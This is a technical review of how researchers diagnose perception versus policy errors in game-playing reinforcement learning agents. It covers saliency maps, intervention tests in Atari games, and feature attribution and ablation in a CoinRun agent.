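Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a paper first posted in 2017, blurred one small region at a time. This is perturbation saliency. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft-edged spot that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 within several pixels. The altered frame is

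I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

which has a smudge at the chosen point and is sharp elsewhere. The network then runs again on the altered frame, with all earlier frames unchanged. If u(a) is the original score for action a and u′(a) is the new one, the saliency of the point is

S = ½ × Σ (u(a) − u′(a))²

where the sum is over all actions. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, which comes to 256 reruns for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They made a separate map for the value function, the agent's own estimate of the reward it can still expect, from the change in that estimate.

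In an invented example, the ball in a Pong frame is approaching the agent's paddle, and the network scores "up" at 2.0, "stay" at 1.0 and "down" at 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.9, 1.1 and 0.5, so the ball's saliency is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.01. Blurring the paddle changes them to 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, so the paddle's saliency is ½ × (1 + 1), or 1. The paddle is 100 times as salient as the ball, and blurring it also changes the preferred action from "up" to "down".

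However, a region can have high saliency even when the agent's action doesn't depend on it. Suppose that blurring the points display raises all three scores by 1. The display's saliency is then 1.5, the highest on the screen, but the agent behaves exactly as before because the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided this by comparing probabilities, but they found that the raw scores gave sharper maps.

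### A Pong agent that hardly used the ball

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached, little was salient except the agent's own paddle, and once the agent had hit its winning shot, the saliency centred on the ball. They concluded that the agent was not robust and had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

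The agent may still have detected the ball, because the method blurs only the current frame and this agent had a memory of earlier ones. A ball in Pong mostly travels in a straight line, so an agent that registered it a few frames ago may not need to look again. In a separate test, the researchers weakened the agent's memory signal by 1% and found that this affected its policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. This is consistent with the agent remembering the ball, although they caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. Later work on agents that follow the opponent's paddle confirmed that Pong agents can also play using cues other than the ball.

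The maps of weaker agents are ambiguous for another reason. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were sensitive to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts, and they failed to avoid the ghosts. They may not have detected the ghosts, or they may have detected them but had little reason to avoid them, since the researchers found that being caught earned a reward of zero, not a penalty. The ghosts would be dark on the map in either case, so the map cannot be used to distinguish a perception error from a policy error.

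Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on agents whose reasons for acting they already knew. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints. All of the agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and showed that the agents given real hints focused on the hint pixels.

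They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

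The improvement amounts to seven students, and some of it may be due to seeing the videos twice. Answers to another question are stronger evidence. When students were asked what the cheating agent mainly used to make decisions, 67.7% named the ball after watching the plain video, and 67.7% named the hint pixels after seeing the saliency map.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the right answer themselves. The test shows that the method can find a strong cue when there is one, but not how often a bright region is unimportant or whether people interpret one correctly when nobody has planted the explanation.

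### A diver "misunderstood as an enemy"

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers had tested their interpretations of saliency maps. In 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Two of the three cases were from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training, and the agent carried on without eating it. They also turned the enemy formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. In the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and confirmed in further games that it died mainly of suffocation.

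These experiments confirm what the agents do, but not what they perceive. The Seaquest agent might suffocate because it can't read its oxygen gauge or because it doesn't know what to do when the gauge is low. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* describes another Seaquest agent that never learned to surface, although its saliency map showed some sensitivity to the gauge. The paper concludes that the agent had recognised the gauge as important but hadn't learned how to respond, which would be a policy error. This is plausible, but an agent can be sensitive to the gauge without being able to read it. One could test the paper's explanation by setting the gauge to different levels and checking whether the agent's estimate of future reward falls as the oxygen runs out.

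Zahavy and colleagues made one of the untested claims about Seaquest, a game in which the player rescues divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. They wrote that a diver "is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy" and that the agent was shooting at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could falsify an abstract concept such as "misunderstanding".

The claim is that the agent mistook the diver for an enemy, but there are at least two other explanations for what the researchers saw. The agent may have distinguished the diver from an enemy but learned to fire at everything because firing carried no penalty. Or it may have been aiming at a shark further along the same line. The diver could be salient and in the line of fire in all three cases.

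Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The diver claim becomes "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to represent divers and enemies alike, resulting in shots at divers". If this is true, replacing the diver with a shark in the same place should hardly change the action scores, and removing the diver to leave empty water should make the agent stop firing. An agent that fires at everything would keep firing after the diver was removed, and so would one that was aiming at a shark behind the diver.

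*HackAtari* (2024) provides tools for such experiments, including versions of Seaquest without enemies, with enemies in random colours, and with an oxygen bar that stays full. If an agent still lined up shots at divers in the version without enemies, it could not be aiming at enemies behind them. But the agent might also behave strangely because it had never played without enemies, so the result would need careful interpretation.

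### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues argue that altering pixels is usually the wrong way to test claims about objects. They sort interventions by what each one changes besides the pixels.

| Intervention | Does the game state change? | Does the concept under test change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Mirroring the screen, so that a tunnel through the bricks is still a tunnel |
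| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes, unintentionally | Moving the player to a new place, which also changes its distance from every enemy |

When an experimenter blurs the ball, the network's scores may change because the blur removes information about the ball's position, or because the network was never trained on blurred images. Moving the ball by editing the game's memory avoids this ambiguity, and a claim about how the agent responds to balls then leads to a definite prediction. The main risk is a "fat-hand" intervention, which also changes another relevant part of the game and makes the result hard to interpret.

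Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set every part of the state. They trained agents on two games and tested three explanations that seemed reasonable from the saliency maps.

The first was the popular account that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, which the mirroring test had already given evidence against. The researchers slid the whole brick pattern sideways in small steps. If the agent had a general idea of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still didn't follow the tunnel as predicted.

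This is good evidence against a general representation of tunnels but weaker evidence about aiming, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had always dug its tunnels on one side might aim well there and be unable to use a tunnel elsewhere.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they held it fixed, made it count down from 3,000, periodically reset it to zero, or periodically changed it to a random number. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, typically because it died early. The agent was therefore using the display somehow. But the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern throughout, so it was almost no help in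 predicting which change would do the most harm.

The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but their results table gives very small p-values for three of them. The links are therefore probably real but weak. Even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274 squared), which is too little to predict the agent's behaviour from the map.

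The last explanation was that the agent paid more attention to enemies as they came closer and so avoided them. It came from watching the maps, where nearby enemies seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency had no consistent relationship with distance. When the experimenters moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlations between saliency and distance for the five enemies were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

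The blurring method gave a less clear result. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, a detectable link remained for only one of the five, and it was weak (−0.126). Much of the original pattern may have come from something that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, such as a particular part of the maze. These results do not establish that the agent failed to detect nearby enemies, because an agent can detect an object without the object's saliency depending on its distance.

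Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps a good source of ideas, and call them an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score, which prompted the researchers to alter it, and this revealed a weakness in the agent. Their experiments covered only two games and one training method. They warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with memory, such as those that Greydanus and colleagues studied.

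### What faithfulness scores measure

Researchers also responded by looking for better maps. A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones the network uses. Researchers have no independent way of knowing which regions those are, so they measure faithfulness indirectly.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five methods on agents for four games. One of its tests replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, a layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network has learned. The blurring method's map changed too little at the first step, although the output layer has the greatest influence on the agent's decision. This happened because the method's formula adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions. When Huber and colleagues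 counted only the change in the score of the agent's chosen action, the map depended much more on the learned weights.

Their other test, insertion, starts with a completely obscured frame. The experimenter uncovers about 1% of the pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient, and records how quickly the network's output recovers. If the map is faithful, the output should recover quickly.

No method was best throughout. Scores varied widely from frame to frame and depended heavily on how the experimenters obscured the picture. One method makes its maps by covering patches of the screen in black. For the Pac-Man agent's estimate of its prospects, this method's maps averaged 3.08 on the insertion test when the hidden pixels were also black, against 0.53 for a random map. When the hidden pixels had random colours, they averaged 0.54, below the random map's 0.85. Switching the method's patches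 from black to grey reversed the pattern. A good insertion score may therefore show little more than that the method and the test alter the picture in similar ways.

In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tried to improve faithfulness by training a second network, VisionMask, to draw the maps. It learns to pick out a small region that is enough to make the agent choose the same action, while leaving so little information in the rest of the picture that the agent has no preference. They compared it with five other methods on six games and driving simulations, using these measures:

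- Accuracy is how often the agent chooses the same action when it receives only the highlighted region, with background in place of everything else.
- Insertion and deletion measure how the probability of the chosen action changes as pixels appear or disappear, starting with the most salient.
- Robustness is how little the map changes when the picture changes slightly.
- Sparseness is how far the map concentrates on a few pixels.

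In Seaquest, VisionMask had an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 44.6% for the blurring method. In a simple driving simulation, the gap was much smaller, at 98.1% against 92.7%. VisionMask trains on nearly the same task that the accuracy test uses, so its high scores partly reflect that training. A method can also score well by highlighting almost everything. RISE, another method, scored 92.0% in Seaquest with maps that included nearly the whole screen, giving a sparseness of only 1.4%.

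Zuo and colleagues also showed maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent. This is weaker evidence than the earlier student survey, whose question had a right answer, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it is wrong.

A more basic limitation for investigating perception errors is that the measures test only faithfulness, meaning whether a map shows which part of the picture the network used. They don't test whether the network interpreted that part correctly. If an agent mistakes a diver for a shark and fires, a map that highlights only the diver could score very well, because the diver's pixels produced the shot.

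One example from Zuo and colleagues comes closer to testing interpretation. A Seaquest agent fired while a shark was following it, and the map highlighted the shark and the oxygen bar. When the researchers removed the shark from the picture, the agent stopped firing, so the shot depended on the shark. Replacing the shark with a diver would have shown whether the agent could tell the two apart.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the agent's action as the standard for explanations. Two agents might both move right when one ball is to their left and another is in the middle, one to catch the middle ball and the other to avoid the left one. A method that looks for whatever produces the action "right" would give the same explanation for both. Yang and colleagues instead look for the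 region that is enough for the agent to earn the same reward as it does with the full picture. This brings the agent's task into the explanation, but it could overlook a misreading that does not lower the reward.

### Experiments on the game itself since 2025

Recent work has increasingly combined saliency maps with controlled changes to the game. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) sum the saliency of each object's pixels and average it over many frames, which leaves less room for picking a striking example. (Researchers had also attributed a CoinRun agent's estimates to whole objects in 2020.) In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO.

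The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the points display and the wall above the bricks, and no agent's play suffered measurably. An experiment like this supports a saliency map much better than a plausible explanation of a single frame does. It also comes close to identifying a perception error, because the new colour changed neither the rules nor the positions of the bricks. The same actions were still right, and the agents chose them when the bricks had their usual colour.

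In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained Pong agents with a second ball that earned no reward. Some of the agents' saliency still fell on that ball. In 100 trials that forced a choice between the balls, the agents mostly went for the one that had been more salient, but sometimes for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. The method requires someone to label the objects beforehand, so it will miss an agent's reliance on anything that wasn't labelled.

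*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains an agent's choice without a saliency map, by searching for the smallest change to the game state that makes the agent choose a different action. The program tries every state one step away, such as a taxi one square to the east or a passenger at another stop, and then works outwards through the states in which the action stays the same. A well-trained taxi agent responded sensibly when it was about to pick up a passenger. Changing the destination never altered its choice, but moving the taxi or the passenger did.

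Elashkin and Grumberg get exact answers because they query the agent itself rather than an approximation of it. But their search is practical only in small worlds, or close to the starting state in larger ones. It also treats the policy as a rule that acts directly on the true state, with no image to interpret. The method can therefore find policy errors, but it can't find misread images like the one Zahavy and colleagues attributed to the agent controlling their submarine.

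Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested an agent's estimate of future reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. They took many game states and made four versions of each, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. An agent that merely associated diamonds with reward would rate any state with a diamond highly. The agent gave its highest estimate to the state with both objects in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had evidently detected both objects and learned how they were related.

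Registering them was not enough for good play, since the same agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of its games. In 69.0% of games it died by walking into lava. Its reward suggests that it did this to avoid starving, rather than because it failed to detect the lava. The agent lost 0.1 for each point of health, so starving reduced its reward, while death by lava ended the game without a penalty. Just before it entered the lava, its food, water or energy was low in 99.2% of cases, and in 71.84% it expected to lose more reward than it gained by continuing. An agent that couldn't detect lava would presumably walk into it when well fed, too.

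When Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it no longer ended its games by walking into lava. This supports the view that the original agent did so because its reward made it worthwhile. But the penalty also gave the new agent a reason to learn to detect lava, which the old one may have lacked. A more direct test would be to replace only the lava with grass in the original agent's observation and see whether it still took the same step.

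## Imagined and hidden objects in a CoinRun agent, 2020

A saliency map can mark a diver in a Seaquest frame without showing whether the network took it for a diver or a shark. To better understand what an agent perceives, researchers in 2020 studied one that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. They traced the agent's estimate of future reward back to parts of its network that respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They concluded that in two frames the network had registered an object that wasn't there.

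### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past moving enemies, stationary buzzsaws and other obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so it can make a practically unlimited number of new levels.

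The researchers trained a convolutional network, which scans a picture for local patterns, for around 2 billion time steps. The network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. Because a still image doesn't show motion, the game paints two small squares in the top left corner, shaded to show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The network's last layer produces ten numbers. Nine are scores for the possible actions, which the program turns into probabilities and uses to draw an action at random. The tenth is the output of the value function.

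Since the coin is the only reward, the value is an estimate of the probability of reaching it, discounted by 0.1% for each time step it will take to get there. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 50 steps, the correct value is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. At 20 steps it is about 98%.

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Failures were rare enough for the researchers to study individually, but their examples therefore come from an agent that almost always plays well.

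### From a hidden layer to named objects

The researchers focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. Each channel responds to a certain kind of pattern wherever it appears in the picture, and the strength of a response is called an activation. Estimating an activation's contribution to the value by multiplying it by the value's sensitivity to a tiny change in it can be inaccurate, because that sensitivity may have been quite different when the activation was weaker.

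The researchers therefore used a method called integrated gradients. It scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual strengths and averages the sensitivity along the way. If F is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations a into a value, then

attribution of activation i = aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ between 0 and a)

and the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the whole difference that the layer's activity makes. The researchers approximated the average with ten points.

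Suppose the value is 0.6 + 0.2c − 0.1b², where c is the response to a coin and b the response to a buzzsaw. In one frame, c is 1 and b is 2, so the value is 0.4, which is 0.2 lower than if both responses were zero. The sensitivity to b at this point is −0.4. Multiplying by b gives −0.8, and adding the coin's +0.2 gives −0.6, three times the real effect. Integrated gradients instead use the average sensitivity as b rises from 0 to 2, which is only −0.2, so they attribute −0.4 to the buzzsaw and +0.2 to the coin. These add up to −0.2, the real effect.

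A frame yields thousands of such numbers, one for every channel at every position. The researchers grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization, which takes a table of non-negative numbers and approximates each row by adding together different amounts of the same few patterns. Each row of their table was one position in one of a few thousand frames, and each column was a channel. They put negative attributions in separate rows and removed the minus signs.

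Here is an invented table with three channels. Pattern 1 is (2, 1, 0) and pattern 2 is (0, 0, 3).

| What is at the position | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Amount of pattern 1 | Amount of pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The edge of a coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A buzzsaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The edge of a coin beside a buzzsaw | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

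The procedure receives only the channel columns, with no labels for objects such as coins, so a person has to name each pattern by looking at the pieces of game images that contain the most of it. When the researchers reduced their CoinRun network to four patterns, they named them "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Each pattern consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

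The names are approximate. The coin pattern also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when the character was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so one channel can represent both without confusing them. Anyone who sees "coin" on a list of active patterns therefore has to check where in the picture the response is.

The sign of an attribution is harder to interpret. Coins usually raised the value estimate and buzzsaws usually lowered it, as expected, but in one frame the buzzsaw pattern had a positive attribution right beside a negative one. The researchers' best guess was that the network splits credit oddly between things that tend to appear together. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level and should together add 2 points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Langosco,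 Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the same difficulty with their own CoinRun agent, using a simpler gradient method. They ignored the signs and looked only at the size of each attribution because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the agent's value estimate.

A positive attribution for a buzzsaw is therefore poor evidence that the network took it for something good. Naderi and colleagues found a clearer example in a Crafter agent, whose value estimate fell when it had useful objects. They swapped the inventories of early and late moments in the same game and changed nothing else. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, the estimate at both moments was lower with the later, fuller inventory. Tools help the agent, but they also indicate that it has already collected most of the available reward.

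### Searching for surprises

Watching an agent that wins nearly every level is a slow way to find mistakes. The researchers instead searched for moments when results differed sharply from the value function's predictions. For this they used generalized advantage estimation, a formula that the training procedure already uses to judge actions. The surprise at a single step t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

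where r is the reward, V is the value and γ is the discount of 0.999. The estimate for a step adds the later surprises with shrinking weights:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t + 1) + (γλ)² δ(t + 2) + …

with λ set to 0.95. A high result means that things went better than the value function predicted, and a low result means that they went worse.

Suppose a phantom coin raises the value from 95% to 98% for one frame, after which it returns to 95%. Ignoring the small discount for time, the result in the frame before the jump is 3 − 0.95 × 3, or 0.15 points, because the fall that follows nearly cancels the rise. In the phantom frame itself, the result is −3 points. A phantom coin therefore looks like a turn for the worse, while a phantom buzzsaw has the opposite effect because it briefly lowers the value.

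Real events can also cause large surprises, so someone still has to inspect each frame the search returns. For example, an enemy may come into view at the edge of the screen, or the program may happen to draw an unlikely action.

The search also finds some errors much more easily than others. If the network fails to detect a buzzsaw but the character happens to jump over it, the value doesn't change and the search misses the error. The two imagined objects that the researchers found are therefore weak evidence of how often the agent imagined objects compared with how often it missed real ones.

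### The coin and the buzzsaw that were not there

At one point the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. At another point the value fell from 94% to 85%, again for one step. The attribution suggested that the network had mistaken the grey-blue character, crouching in front of a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The picture also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the character.

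The researchers called these cases hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so this report classes them as phantom detections rather than perception errors, which must lead to a wrong action. The action scores come from the same last layer as the value, so a longer-lasting phantom could well have affected them.

Both mistakes are plausible given how the network seems to recognise objects. In one typical frame, the ten largest attributions accounted for more than 80% of the total, so a few small spots in the picture largely determined the value. The researchers also tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen part of the network, a technique that produces recognisable shapes for networks trained on photographs. Beyond the first layer, it produced only featureless clouds of colour. They think CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the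 network can rely on small arrangements of pixels. A rule such as "yellowish curve beside a wall" would detect nearly every coin in the game but would occasionally mistake scenery for a coin.

The explanation for the coin is open to doubt, however. Coins in ordinary CoinRun levels always appear at the end of the level, where there is also a long wall. The network may have responded to the end of the level rather than to a coin, and a jump from 95% to 98% would fit either explanation. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. But their network was larger and trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the result may not apply here. One could find out by comparing the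 value estimates for four versions of the frame, with the shape, the wall, both or neither.

The evidence for the buzzsaw explanation is weaker because the attributions in that frame were unusual. Most of the patterns had large positive and negative attributions at the same time, which the researchers could not explain well. They also found that in such extreme frames, much of the attribution often belongs to none of the named patterns. An experimenter could test the diagnosis by changing the character's colour, which CoinRun allows, and checking whether the value still falls.

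### The buzzsaw behind the enemy

The only buzzsaw that led the agent to make a fatal move was a real one, which a moving enemy temporarily hid from view while the character was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it.

A better detector would not have helped, because the network received a single frame that showed an enemy and no buzzsaw. An observer who remembered the earlier frames would have known that the buzzsaw was still there. Ground-truth substitution gives the agent everything such an observer could have inferred, so the test would be to redraw the frame with the buzzsaw in front of the enemy and run the network again. If the agent then avoids the buzzsaw, the failure was a perception error caused by missing memory. If it still moves right, either the policy was at fault or the program sampled an unlucky action.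 The researchers found that unlucky sampling often contributed to failures, so the test should compare action probabilities rather than a single sampled action.

For this game and reward, waiting whenever an enemy could be hiding something would be the wrong way to make up for the agent's lack of memory. Waiting ten steps reduces the value by 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and buzzsaws ended only 0.37% of levels. An agent that waited ten steps once in every level would therefore lose more than it gained, even if it avoided every buzzsaw. Waiting only when an enemy covers the spot where the character is about to land might still be worthwhile, but adding memory is the better repair. In traffic, where the hidden object may be a child, the same calculation would favor waiting.

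The researchers describe two other failures. In one, the platform where the character was going to land had moved below the edge of the picture, and the agent did not steer far enough to the right to reach it. Memory would probably have helped here as well. In the other, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump while the character was standing on a box. Pressing "down" on a box also makes the character step off, and it dropped onto an enemy. Nothing in the description suggests that the network misread the picture, so this looks like a policy error.

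Memory might also have protected the agent from the two imagined objects. A network that combined several frames could discount a coin that appears for one step and vanishes. The researchers gave the network no memory so that they would not have to visualise several frames at once. This made the agent easier to study but left it vulnerable to the hidden buzzsaw.

### Blinding the agent on purpose

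The evidence so far is individual frames and the researchers' interpretation of them. To test their labels, the researchers removed a pattern from the network and checked which obstacles the agent then ran into.

If v is the pattern to remove, written as a list of numbers with one for each channel, the edit replaces the activations a at every position with

a′ = a − v (v · a) / (v · v)

before the next layer receives them. In the invented table above, removing the coin pattern (2, 1, 0) from the activations (4, 2, 3) leaves (0, 0, 3). The coin's contribution has gone and the buzzsaw's is untouched. Because the real patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, the edit came close to disconnecting that channel.

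The researchers made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent in a version of the game where buzzsaws were invisible but could still kill the character. The table shows the share of levels the agent failed because of each obstacle.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several obstacles or other |
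|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common without increasing any other kind of failure. The second edit was nearly as precise, though deaths from enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the label "buzzsaw" led to a definite prediction about what the agent would start to hit.

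The last row of the table can be used to calculate how blind the edited agent was. Complete blindness raised the failure rate from 0.37% to 32.20%, an increase of 31.83 percentage points. The edit raised it to 12.76%, an increase of 12.39 points, or about 39% of the effect of complete blindness. The researchers repeated the edit to remove more, but could not get beyond about 50% of that effect without damaging the agent's other abilities.

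The 39% is a share of the extra deaths, so the share of buzzsaws that the agent failed to register could be higher or lower. Even when buzzsaws were invisible, about two thirds of levels did not end in a collision with one. But the gap between 12.76% and 32.20% implies that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Clues from the surroundings, such as the shape of a platform, cannot explain the gap because they were equally available when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the information must have come from the buzzsaws' own pixels through other channels. When the researchers sorted the layer's activations into 16 patterns, two responded to buzzsaws, and one of those also responded to platforms.

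These other routes make a missed detection harder to diagnose. If the character runs into a buzzsaw while the buzzsaw pattern is inactive, this shows only that one route failed, and the network may still have registered the obstacle through another. The edited agent avoided many buzzsaws even with that pattern removed.

The edited agents could be useful for checking other diagnostic methods. Most of their extra deaths are perception errors by construction, since the policy avoided the same obstacles before the edit. An experimenter would therefore know that a diagnosis that attributed these deaths to the policy was wrong. Greydanus and colleagues used planted hint pixels to check saliency maps in much the same way.

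### Why varied levels may make an agent easier to read

The researchers could find recognisable detectors only in agents trained on many different game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop features people can interpret at some level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and tends not to otherwise. CoinRun varies the positions of objects between game levels, and the layer that located objects had the clearest features. The game's small set of images and simple rules of motion stay the same, and the layers before and after that one were harder to interpret.

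*Understanding RL Vision* argues that a network trained on a few levels can memorise them, so training doesn't push it to develop a general coin detector. An agent trained on only 100 levels fits this description. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects.

To measure the effect, the researchers chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks on each. Two of the researchers then rated eight features per network, judging whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. The averages below are calculated from their published figures.

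| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

All of the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so success in training did not reveal the difference. The broad trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but could sometimes guess from how smoothly its value rose. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have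 exaggerated it.

As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents became noticeably better at unseen levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". They had tried adding pixel-level variety, using noise and randomly generated pictures for the game's objects, but this did not improve the images they generated from the network.

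If the hypothesis is right, perception errors would be hardest to diagnose by this method in agents with narrow training, which are also the agents most likely to fail in a new place.

### Later work on CoinRun and similar agents

Few researchers took up the method at first. *200 COP in MI*, part of a series begun in December 2022 on open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, lists the CoinRun analysis as one of two main attempts to reverse-engineer agents trained by reward. Its author warned that they did not know the field well. The list suggests using the same tools to predict when a CoinRun agent will pursue the wrong goal.

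Langosco's group had already applied the original tools to an agent that ignored a coin moved away from the end of the level. In ordinary levels, one pattern clearly picked out coins. In the altered levels, coins appeared in several patterns, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and mostly no longer had a positive attribution. Either the coin detector responded less in the new setting, which would be a problem of perception, or it responded as before and the later layers gave it less weight. One of the original researchers said that both were probably involved, and that one could check by reusing the patterns from ordinary levels on the altered ones.

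A recent study of Heist, a maze game with coloured keys and locks, suggests that object detectors may not always be so separate. The network was similar in size, with five convolutional layers. The keys have to be collected in a fixed order, and in the later convolutional layers the same channels responded to all of them. The strength of the response indicated which key was the current target. In a maze without locks, the agent normally went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. Someone looking for a "green key" channel in that layer would not have found one, although the network clearly distinguished the keys.

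In the same study, the researchers trained probes on each layer. A probe on the fourth of the five convolutional layers identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, while probes for the direction of the next move were most accurate after the convolutional layers, at 67.3%. This is roughly what we would expect if the convolutional layers select the target and the later layers determine how to reach it. Such a division would make it easier to separate perception from policy in an end-to-end agent, but a probe shows only that information is present, and the researchers studied a single game.

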